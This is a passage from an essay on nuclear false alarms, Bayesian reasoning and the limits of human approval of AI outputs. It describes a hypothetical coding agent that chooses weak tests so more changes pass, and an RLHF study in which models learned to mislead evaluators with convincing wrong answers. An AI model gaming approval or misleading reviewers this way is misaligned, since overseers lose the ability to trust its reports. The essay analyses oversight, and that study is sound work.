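| Two alarms, 1 fault in 100 shared | 98 | 110 | 47% |
| One alarm, independent sensor silent | 1 | 9,990 | 0.01% |

The fourth row is the most worrying. If only one in a hundred of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also affects the second, the chance of attack after two alarms falls from 91% to 47%. Years of testing can fail to reveal such a rare connection, and an officer who assumes the sensors are fully independent will be far too confident that an attack is under way.

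In the last row, a sensor's silence lowers the estimated probability of an attack from 1% to about 0.01%, provided that the sensor would have detected a real attack by then. Silence from a ground radar that cannot yet detect the missiles does not change the estimate.

The result also depends on the starting odds. In a severe crisis, someone might reasonably put the chance of attack at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, and a single alarm would then raise it to about 50%. A president may know more about the political situation than the officers on duty, so his judgment could improve the estimate here. It could also make the estimate worse, since a president who already expects an attack needs less evidence to believe in one.

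The same arithmetic applies to a coding agent's diagnosis. If the programmer asks the agent whether it is sure, the second answer comes from the same model reading the same files and will probably repeat any mistake in the first. Asking a different model to review the agent's summary can catch only errors visible in the summary. Opening the folder is more like consulting the radar, because its contents don't depend on the agent's diagnosis.

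### 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's command centre showed a simulated mass missile attack on North America as if it were real, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles already on their way. According to the U.S. Space Force, staff had scheduled a test of new warning software that was to simulate a third world war on an off-line backup system. The simulated data somehow reached the live system. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, reports that NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody had been able to reproduce the exact failure.

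Brown explained the alarm to Carter in a memo that Odom (1979) passed on under the title *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false and began the procedures for a mass raid. The officer in charge at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers and is one level below the conference that includes the president. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, but the president was not aboard.

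Doubts arose within a minute because officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some data directly from the sensors, and it did not match the processed version from NORAD. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected none of the 200 missiles on the screen. NORAD's own staff noticed inconsistencies at about the same time. Brown told Carter that the conference had judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. An Air Force history page, *November 9, 1979*, gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. The two figures may measure slightly different intervals.

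Brown concluded that the system's design "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". It did so by giving people a second source of data. The test scenario was meant to look like an attack, and in every example Brown gave, officers recognized that it wasn't one because sensors that should have detected something hadn't. An officer with equally good judgment but only the NORAD screen would have had much less evidence to work with.

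### June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later the number went up, and it soon reached 200. Officers telephoned NORAD, where the staff saw no missiles. In less than two minutes, Strategic Air Command had sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

Brown gave Carter a minute-by-minute account in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Six minutes after the first false display, Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles that had all supposedly landed already.

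According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. A fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated also states that the sensors with direct connections to the Pentagon, Strategic Air Command and NORAD showed no hostile missiles.

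The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the rules for such a conference also required the Pacific Command to get its airborne command post ready to fly. The aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and Strategic Air Command stood down its crews a minute later.

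NORAD tried to find the fault by running its computers in the same configuration, and on 6 June the fault returned. This time Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, the Pentagon's showed six and the Pentagon's alternate command post's showed 2,020. Bomber crews started their engines again and stood down after 17 minutes. Engineers had changed the software after the first alarm to recognise this error, but the change failed to stop it.

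The sources disagree about which level of conference the second alarm reached. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, lists it among the threat assessment conferences. Brown described only the lower-level missile display conference, and a White House memo from the same day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), also places the alarm below a threat assessment conference. The two accounts from the time are more likely to be right.

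Investigators traced the fault to a chip in a device that prepared NORAD's messages for transmission. To test its lines, NORAD continually sent the other command posts messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so it never showed the false missiles. NORAD could therefore tell the other command posts that it saw no attack, but it could not see what it was sending them.

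Engineers then gave NORAD a display of its outgoing messages and removed missile counts from the test messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with direct sensor data under most conditions before alerting crews. Later in June, the Joint Chiefs of Staff directed commands not to move forces in response to computer-generated warnings unless sensor data confirmed them. These changes improved the information officers received and the default response to a warning, and did not rely on officers being more careful.

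The random twos made the fault easier to spot. If the chip had sent the same plausible number to every command post, two of the three reasons for doubt would have disappeared, and officers would have had to rely on the sensors alone.

### 26 September 1983

The best-known false alarm happened at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow. The usual story of that night comes largely from the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, and no official record as detailed as the American memos supports it. He told it to the BBC thirty years later, for *Stanislav Petrov* (2013).

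A siren sounded and a red screen displayed the word "launch". The system rated the warning's reliability as "highest". A minute later it reported a second missile, then a third, fourth and fifth. The satellites' sensors had misidentified sunlight reflecting off clouds as rocket engines. According to an account on armscontrol.ru, the system reported further launches as different clouds began to reflect the light.

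Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. Other operators watching the American missile forces told him they had registered nothing. He was also suspicious of how clear the warning was, since it had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks and he was not sure this was possible in the circumstances. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016), he thought a real first strike would involve many more than five missiles and did not fully trust the new satellites.

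The five reports were little stronger evidence of an attack than one, because they all came from the same satellite system looking at similar clouds. Someone who treated them as independent would have become almost certain of an attack. If the checks all examined the same satellite data, they had the same weakness, and a high reliability rating meant only that the data had passed every check, as data from sunlit clouds evidently could.

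Petrov telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He then waited 23 minutes before he could be sure that no missiles had landed. He later put the odds that the warning was false at fifty-fifty and said he had never been certain. His judgment was much more uncertain than those of the American officers, who could see within minutes that their screens did not match their sensor readings.

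It is hard to establish that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though popular accounts often credit him with it. The claim assumes that Soviet leaders would have launched on a warning alone, but the Soviet Union had built its forces largely to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. Others may also have known of the warnings. Petrov remembered callers asking him for more information, so the account on armscontrol.ru considers it possible that the warnings went automatically to the General Staff. His testimony does show that he had other evidence, knew the system well enough to distrust it, and sent his superiors a different message from the one on his screen.

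### Who caught the errors

In all three cases, duty officers and their commanders caught the error, and there is no good evidence that the person with launch authority took part. When Hart and Goldwater reported in October 1980, there had never been a missile attack conference, the kind that brings in the president. In the eighteen months to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences about possible threats, but only four threat assessment conferences. Carter read the fact sheet on the 3 June alarm two days later.

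In one famous story, an alarm came much closer to reaching the president. According to the memoir of former CIA director Robert Gates, Brzezinski said that Odom woke him at three in the morning on 9 November 1979 to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then 2,200. Odom called again to cancel the alarm one minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone the president. But Brown's memo about that day mentions no such call, and the hour and missile counts fit the alarm of 3 June 1980 at least as well, so Brzezinski or Gates may have confused the two.

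Carter probably could have added little even if he had joined one of these calls. Odom noted after the October 1979 alarm that he could have connected Brzezinski and the president instantly, but that the data were too uncertain for either to decide anything with confidence. The officer in charge had decided not to bring in more senior officials because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom said the officer should have brought them in under the procedures, but the officer was better placed than any of them to know what the missing radar report meant.

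Hart and Goldwater also recommended that the people who determine whether an attack is happening remain separate from those responsible for the response. This keeps the judgment about the attack from depending on what the responders are ready to do. A coding agent usually has nothing like these layers. The model's first interpretation goes straight to the person who approves its actions, who has to check that interpretation, as a duty officer would, and also decide whether to act on it, as the president would.

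The record is reassuring about only one kind of error. If we treat each known false alarm as a wrong proposal, the officers refused them all, a detection rate of 100%. To measure oversight, we also need to know what share of right proposals they would have refused, and no real attack has ever tested that. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have recognised a genuine attack if stray data had come first. Brown told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead people to ignore a real one.

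The false alarms also happened in fairly favourable conditions. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officers might have reacted more strongly if Soviet missile tests had coincided with a false alarm or if relations had been worse. A coincidental test would have been especially dangerous because the sensors would have shown real missiles, removing the officers' best reason for doubt. Sagan also criticises defence officials for blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape rather than the design of the command system. The changes to NORAD's messages support his criticism, since a single wrong digit could turn the old test message into a report of an attack.

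### AI in warning and decision support

Warning systems relied on machine classification long before modern AI. In 1980, their satellites compared what they detected with stored heat patterns. In machine learning, by contrast, a program derives its own rules from examples, and people may be unable to inspect those rules. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) raises the obvious worry that if people don't know how an AI system reached its conclusion, they can't be sure its assessment is right.

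Documented programmes are easy to confuse with officials' aims and analysts' fears. One documented programme is Pathfinder, which General Glen VanHerck, then the head of NORAD, described to the Senate in 2021. It uses machine learning to combine data from many sensors, mostly to help NORAD find aircraft and cruise missiles that its older software would have missed. Pathfinder supports warning work at the same headquarters, but it isn't evidence that AI decides whether a ballistic missile attack has begun.

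The statements from 2025 and 2026 are mostly less specific. General Cotton said that Strategic Command will use AI to speed up human decisions, but he did not identify the software or the stage at which it would operate. Robin Geiss of the UN's disarmament research institute said in October 2026 that AI is already entering early warning and information gathering. He is well placed to know, but he named no system. The General Assembly expressed concern that AI could distort decisions and shorten the time to respond, which is a forecast rather than a finding about equipment in use.

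Software that schedules satellite maintenance would hardly affect the president's decision, but software that classifies detections, or turns them into a confidence figure, would affect two of the elements the president is least able to check. The greatest risk may come from a program that combines satellite and radar data into a single assessment. It could be more accurate than the officers on average and still remove the comparison between separate sources that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Its developers could preserve that comparison by continuing to send the raw sensor data to the command posts by another route.

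### Framing by a system that has aims

The test data, the chip and the clouds caused false alarms by accident. But people who prepare evidence often have a stake in whether others believe it, and an AI system that pursues goals might too. *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), an economics paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, shows how much influence someone can have by choosing what to investigate, even if they have to report the results truthfully.

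In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction every time and a judge wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge will convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without evidence she would acquit everyone, and with a perfect investigation she would convict exactly the guilty 30%.

The prosecutor can do better by choosing a less informative investigation. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. He designs a test that comes out positive for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones, and negative for the other 40. The judge knows all of this. When she sees a positive result, she calculates that the defendant is as likely to be guilty as not, and convicts. She convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and nobody has told her anything false.

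The judge decides as well as she can with the evidence she has, but the investigation benefits only the prosecutor. Her verdicts are right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone.

Under the earlier measure, a conviction counts as an approval and an innocent defendant as a wrong proposal. The judge refuses 40 of the 70 wrong proposals and none of the right ones, so she scores about 0.57. Her oversight is far from nominal by that measure, yet 30 of her 60 approvals are wrong. She would also need to know the share of proposals that are wrong to judge how far to trust an approval.

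A coding agent could be in the prosecutor's position if its training had rewarded it for getting changes approved. Suppose it proposes ten changes, three of them good, to a programmer who approves any change that is at least as likely to be good as bad. The agent chooses which tests to run. If it picks tests that catch all seven bad changes, it gets three approvals. It can get six while reporting every test result truthfully if it picks tests that catch only four of the bad changes, because half of the six changes that pass are then good.

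The programmer can limit this by asking for stronger evidence. In the model, the largest share of proposals she would approve is the share that are good divided by the certainty she demands. At 50% certainty, this is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%. If she demanded 90%, she would approve at most a third of the proposals, and only one in ten of those approvals would be wrong. Choosing the tests herself would help even more, because the agent's influence comes from deciding what to look at.

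The model also assumes that the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed his investigation, an important advantage that a real approver may lack. A programmer who sees that all the tests passed may not know why the agent chose those tests. If she takes any passed test as proof that a change is good, the agent could choose tests that every change passes and get all ten changes approved without making a false statement.

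## Approving outputs the approver cannot evaluate

A programmer who chooses the tests herself removes much of an agent's influence over her, but only if she can find a test that bad work would fail, and for some outputs she can't. An output is evaluable for an approver who can tell a good output of that kind from a bad one with the time and means available. A contract in Finnish is evaluable for a Finnish lawyer, and for anyone else who has a week and enough money to hire one.

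How well an approver can evaluate an output limits the score they can reach on the earlier measure of oversight, even if they use every available check. The programmer who deleted the cache folder without looking fell far short of that limit, since the deletion was easy to evaluate. A reminder to look could have helped the programmer, but it would not help someone who looked and still couldn't evaluate the output.

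### Four ways of checking

An approver can redo the work, inspect it, test its results, or trust the track record of whoever produced it.

Redoing the work means solving the problem independently and comparing the answers. This catches almost any error that the two workers don't share. It also takes about as much effort as the original work, so a user who redid everything would have no reason to employ an agent.

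Inspecting an output means following the work step by step, which takes much less effort for some outputs than for others. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 is right. To check a report that a large program contains no security flaws, however, the reader would have to search the program again.

Testing means checking whether a result does what it should, regardless of how the work was done. A programmer can run an agent's code, but the run covers only the cases she tries. Some tests also come too late, such as learning that someone needed a folder only after deleting it.

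Trusting a track record requires no look at the output at all. The approver asks how often the same source has been right before.

| | President, report of an attack | User, agent's plan | User, agent's code | User, agent's research report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redo | No, though officers may have a second sensor | Yes, with expertise | Yes, but it uses up the time saved | Only in part |
| Inspect | The briefing, not the data behind it | Yes, except for what the agent overlooked | Yes, if it is short and clear | Yes, where it cites sources |
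| Test | Only by waiting for impact | Sometimes, on a copy | Yes | Rarely before acting on it |
| Track record | Contains no real attack | For similar tasks | For similar tasks | For similar topics |

### Checking a warning or a strike option

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports on a February 2025 workshop in Washington, where 30 people from nuclear and AI policy discussed AI in nuclear command and control. The presenters worried more about AI outputs that support a rapid decision and that humans cannot validate than about outputs that humans can validate without time pressure.

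That distinction covers both time and means, and an approver can have one without the other. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* lists them separately among its conditions for a less risky use of AI. People should have enough time to review the output, and there should be a clear ground truth, meaning facts they can compare it with. More time would help planners check a list of targets. It would help much less with an assessment of what an enemy leader intends, a task for which Lin considers AI poorly suited because it lacks a clear ground truth.

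AI-written strike options could therefore be easier to evaluate than AI-written warnings. Planners and lawyers could inspect each option that software generated years ahead before it went into the black book, but they couldn't do this for an option generated during the call. One question in a background paper for the workshop is how a president should assess options from a very capable AI system compared with those from military and civilian leaders, whom Congress has often confirmed or promoted. Confirmation gives those officials a democratic standing that software lacks, and the president can question them about their reasons. But confirmation doesn't make their options right, and nobody can test a plan for nuclear war beforehand.

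The workshop's participants counted early warning among the low-stakes uses, at least where older, rule-based software combines several streams of data. But by the presenters' own distinction, it belongs with the most worrying uses, because leaders would have to act on a warning within minutes. In another background paper, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute considers it unlikely that there would be time to verify an AI system's conclusions independently.

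Lin describes an extreme case in which software does everything from processing the sensor data to sending the national leader a high-confidence recommendation. The leader then has only the information the software supplied, so they can't tell a reliable recommendation from an unreliable one.

He also argues that an AI system combining all the warning data in November 1979 would "almost certainly" have mistaken the simulated attack for a real one, because a realistic exercise supplies the same data as a real attack. Accounts of that day support a narrower conclusion, that where the checker got its data mattered more than whether it was human. The simulated missiles appeared on NORAD's processed display, while the satellites and radars showed nothing. Software that read only the processed data would have made the mistake, but software that read the sensors directly might have noticed the conflict,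 as the officers did.

Waiting, as Petrov did, is an excellent way for a president to test a warning. Only a leader who doesn't need to launch before impact can wait, so a president's ability to evaluate a warning depends partly on nuclear policy. No improvement in the software would have the same effect as a policy that allows waiting.

### What a track record is worth

An approver who can't redo, inspect or test an output can judge it only by its source's track record. That record shows how often the source has been right overall, but the approver needs to know how likely this output is to be right.

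The invented missile sensor described earlier was right on 99.9% of occasions, yet about 99% of its alarms were false.

An agent's record can mislead in the same way. An agent might run 1,000 commands, of which 990 are routine and ten delete data that nobody has backed up. If it gets all the routine commands right and five of the deletions wrong, its overall accuracy is 99.5%, but its accuracy on the deletions, where a mistake does lasting harm, is 50%.

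A separate record for dangerous commands would help, but these commands are rare, so the record would be short. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 1,000 flawless deletions, the failure rate could still plausibly be 3 in 1,000. If a mistake destroys 100 hours of work, that rate would lose an average of 18 minutes per deletion, so a deletion that saves five minutes would not be worth the risk. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million flawless deletions.

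Nobody can collect such a record for nuclear warning, because the data would include no real attacks and most of the quiet days looked nothing like a crisis. The workshop's background material notes that AI systems often struggle when conditions differ from those in their training, as they would on the first day of a nuclear war. A new version of a model raises a milder form of the same problem, because the record comes from its predecessor.

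### Wrong answers that look right

The people who train language models also rely on human judgment, and the training can make that judgment less reliable. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this effect. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers adjust the first model to earn high predicted ratings. The danger is that the first model can earn high ratings for answers that seem right but are wrong.

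The experiment compared models before and after this kind of training on two tasks. In the first task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version on ratings of such arguments and another on a general set of people's preferences between chatbot replies. In the second task, the model wrote a short program. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which model had produced the output.

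After the models were trained, evaluators approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The table converts the paper's figures for wrongly approved outputs into detection rates.

| Task and training signal | Detection rate before | Detection rate after | All judgments wrong, before | All judgments wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
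| Questions, ratings of arguments | 59.0% | 34.9% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 70.4% | 52.1% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the worst case, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Their effort had not dropped, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

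Training had weakened both inspection and testing. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests, and wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the tests in the original collection. A program with that pass rate would pass three randomly chosen tests about 2% of the time. But the evaluators tended to write simple tests, which the model had learned to pass.

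The programming result has an obvious weakness because the researchers didn't train that model on human ratings. They rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the collection, which directly encourages programs that pass simple tests. They defend this by showing that the reward correlated with human judgments (0.59) nearly as well as two humans' judgments correlated with each other (0.63). The two question-answering results show the same effect without this shortcut. When the researchers instead rewarded correct outputs, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often.

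The models were small even for 2024, and the evaluators had little time, so these percentages are not reliable estimates of the error rates of people who review current systems. But the experiment shows that ordinary training can unintentionally make outputs harder to evaluate. Developers may not notice, because they would see approval rising and take it for progress.

### Proofs that a computer can check

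Mathematics should be the best case for an approver, since a reader can follow a proof from beginning to end. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, mostly the work of an unreleased model. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro, a commercial version of the company's chatbot. A specialist who spent one week on each manuscript would need almost fourteen years to review them all.

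For some of the results, a computer can do much of the checking. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and an ordinary program verifies that it does. A reader who trusts that program doesn't need to trust the model or understand the proof, but does need to confirm that the theorem written in Lean is the one mathematicians care about. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version and that Lean can't establish whether a result is new or important.

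The rest depend on human readers, and problems appeared within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats the company's statement that an internal audit found the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

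Faults had already been found in 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, but the error rate is unknown because that figure leaves out any faults nobody had found. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Nobody can yet say which proofs those are, so his estimate is of little use to a mathematician who wants to build on a particular unverified result.

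Expertise did not always make the manuscripts easier to evaluate. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, an expert on Lean, looked at 30 in his own field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

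The record of earlier models does not settle the matter either. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof, and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish in such work without expert review. After hearing from experts, it judged at least five attempts likely to be correct, but one that it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. The October model is newer and probably better. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which would at least give outsiders a fuller record to judge it by.

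A reader can misunderstand what a successful Lean check has verified. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). The researchers wrote a faulty proof that factorised it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked ChatGPT to translate that proof into Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the right factors. A user who saw only that the Lean code had passed could easily conclude that the original argument was sound.

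Bastounis and colleagues found a less elementary mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. In September 2026, the company announced a proof that solutions to these equations can break down in a finite time. At one step, the written paper claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. The Lean code also reaches its result by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean code therefore can't show that the written proof is right, though they don't claim that the proof is wrong.

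How much this matters depends on what the approver is approving. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean version, but it doesn't help someone who wants to reuse an intermediate step from the paper. Similarly, when an agent's code passes its tests, the programmer has evidence about the code but not about the agent's explanation of it.

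Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of working out whether any given program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem for every case. But their result, too, concerns a method that would work for every text. People can still compare one paper with one piece of code, as the researchers did, although it takes expertise and time.

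In late October, OpenAI claimed another result, on the mathematical foundations of particle physics, but withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then, outsiders cannot redo, inspect or test the work, and can judge the claim only by the company's record.

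### AI that helps people check AI

If people can't evaluate an AI system's output on their own, other AI systems might help them. Researchers call this scalable oversight because they hope human supervision can keep up as the systems become more capable. One method is critique, in which a model points out flaws in an output to a person. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. Task decomposition splits a large problem into parts small enough for a person to judge.

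The case for critique is that confirming a flaw is often much easier than finding it. In the Navier–Stokes work, for example, the researchers told ChatGPT, running a version of GPT-6 Astra, that they were worried about a particular step in the proof and asked for any discrepancies. After 3 minutes and 24 seconds, the model identified the mismatch between four and five derivatives and gave the page of the paper and the lines of code where each appeared. The researchers could then check both places themselves. This was a favourable test, since they are mathematicians and had already told the model where to look.

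The usual objection is that the approver must now trust the helper. When the mathematician writing in Information Age asked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about the October release, the answer was that at least one high-profile result was "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a complete expert audit. That may be right, but a reader who can't follow the proof can't tell whether the proof or the criticism is mistaken, and asking a third model would only add another opinion to evaluate.

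This regress stops if the helper produces something the person can check. A line number, a counterexample or a complete Lean proof can be useful even if nobody trusts the model that produced it, whereas a bare verdict is useful only to someone who already has reason to trust the model. Aghion and Tirole's distinction between hard and soft information applies here too, and an approver can insist on hard information.

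A critic's output is harder to interpret when it finds no errors. Suppose 10 programs out of 100 are wrong, and a critic flags eight of them along with nine of the 90 good ones. Two of the 83 unflagged programs are wrong, so an unflagged program has about a 2.4% chance of being wrong, down from 10% before the review. But if those two have the most serious errors, and the critic misses them because it learned from the same data as the programs' author, the absence of a flag is no evidence that they are correct.

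In debate, each side has a reason to expose its opponent's mistakes, but the human judge may still favour the more convincing speaker, a weakness that Wen and colleagues found in their evaluators. Decomposition, or splitting a task into parts, makes each part easier to judge but does not make the whole reliable. If a plan has 100 parts, each independently 99% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is 37%. The parts may also fit together badly. Wen and colleagues reviewed research on these methods in 2024 and found that most studies had not tested them on the subtle, misleading errors that people need the most help with.

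A person or a second model can also read the reasoning that many language models write before they answer. The monitorability of that text is how well a reader can use it to work out what the model is doing and why. Reading it would be a valuable form of inspection if the text were complete, readable and closely connected to how the model reached its answer, but none of these is guaranteed. OpenAI's October release included abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families, and whoever shortens the reasoning decides which steps a reader can question. The Federation of American Scientists noted in 2025 that AI systems have also shown signs in controlled settings of being able to deceive their users, so an approver can't assume that a model's own account is sincere.

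In a launch call, a helper could usefully point out that the radars should have detected the missiles by now but haven't. An officer could confirm that by looking at the radar data. If the helper only lowered the stated chance of an attack from 95% to 60%, the president would have another number he couldn't check.

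## Time pressure and deference to machines

The readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment had three minutes for each answer. Many approvers have less time, and others have enough but don't use it because the machine is usually right. In both cases, a sign-off can become nominal even though the approver was capable of finding the error.

### The time budget of a launch

A missile launched from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in about half that time, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the president wants to retaliate before the missiles land, every step from detection to launch has to fit into that time. Analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and choose one. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, described the system as "designed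 for speed and decisiveness" and not for debating the decision.

If the estimate refers to a 30-minute flight, everything except the president's decision takes more than 20 minutes. An attack from nearby submarines would then leave no time to decide unless officers shortened some of the other steps. They could not shorten all of them, because ground radars may not see an intercontinental missile for the first ten minutes, and sending the order and firing the land-based missiles takes about three minutes more. Officers could most easily save time on the conference call and the discussion of options, which are also the president's only chance to ask questions. If the president has eight minutes, a three-minute briefing and two minutes on the options leave three for questions.

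This deadline doesn't apply to every launch. The president could order the first nuclear strike in a conventional war, and would then have time to consult. Even after a warning of an attack he could wait, since bombers can leave their bases and submarines might survive. The Congressional Research Service adds that options for a prompt launch may no longer dominate American plans as they did in the Cold War.

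Analysts disagree about whether to keep those options at all. Critics argue that a president who could not launch so quickly would have better information by the time he decided. Defenders reply that he can already choose to wait, and that he and his advisers would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack. They are right that nobody forces a president to launch quickly, but as long as he can, he is under pressure to do so because he may lose the land-based missiles and part of the command system if he waits. The critics' proposal would remove that pressure, but the country would have to accept losing those missiles in a real attack.

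### Whether faster machines give people more time

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes an inherent shortage of time from an induced one. In nuclear warning, the shortage is inherent because a missile's flight time limits how long people have to decide. A shortage is induced when superiors press people to keep pace with a machine.

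AI looks like an obvious remedy for inherent time pressure. Amoroso and colleagues find this argument in the 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Software that processes sensor data faster and with fewer errors would leave leaders more of the 30 minutes to deliberate. Software that detected launch preparations could help even more, since it might add hours.

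Amoroso and colleagues doubt that leaders would get the minutes AI saves, because checking its output could use them up. People would have to check every time, since one false alarm could start a nuclear war. A high average accuracy doesn't predict what a system will do in a particular case, and it's often unclear how a system reached its answer. Researchers who deliberately try to fool AI systems have also found that the systems make mistakes no person would make.

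The disagreement depends on how much checking the software adds, because officers already have to check the present system. Suppose they now take four minutes to assess a warning and one to check the assessment. If software cuts the assessment to one minute but the check grows to three, the president gains a minute. If the check grows to five, he loses one. Amoroso and colleagues claim only that the extra checking may cancel the time saved, and they offer no measurements.

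Whether a human has time to check an AI assessment probably depends on the system's design. If radar data will arrive anyway, comparing them with an AI assessment need not take longer than comparing them with any other. If the only way to check the assessment is to work out why a neural network reached it, ten minutes won't be enough.

A president could also skip the check and use all the saved minutes to think, but he would have less reason to believe the warning. Governments might instead use the saved time to act sooner. Amoroso and colleagues describe a race in which commanders feel they must decide in seconds because their opponents do. In such a race, faster software on both sides would give neither more time to think.

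### Shortages that organisations create

Amoroso and colleagues illustrate an induced shortage of time with investigations by *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* into Israel's use of AI to select bombing targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. An anonymous source told the reporters that automation had raised output "from 50 targets a year to 100 targets a day". Reviewers had to approve or reject the suggestions, and one said that superiors judged them by how many targets they generated. Another source said that reviewing each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant took about 20 seconds, mainly to make sure that the target was male. The system reportedly made errors in about 10% of cases.

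Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, consider early reports that reviews lasted seconds likely to be incorrect, citing later *Washington Post* reporting. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If so, the commanders had already decided how many errors to tolerate by the time a reviewer saw a name, and a slower review might have changed little.

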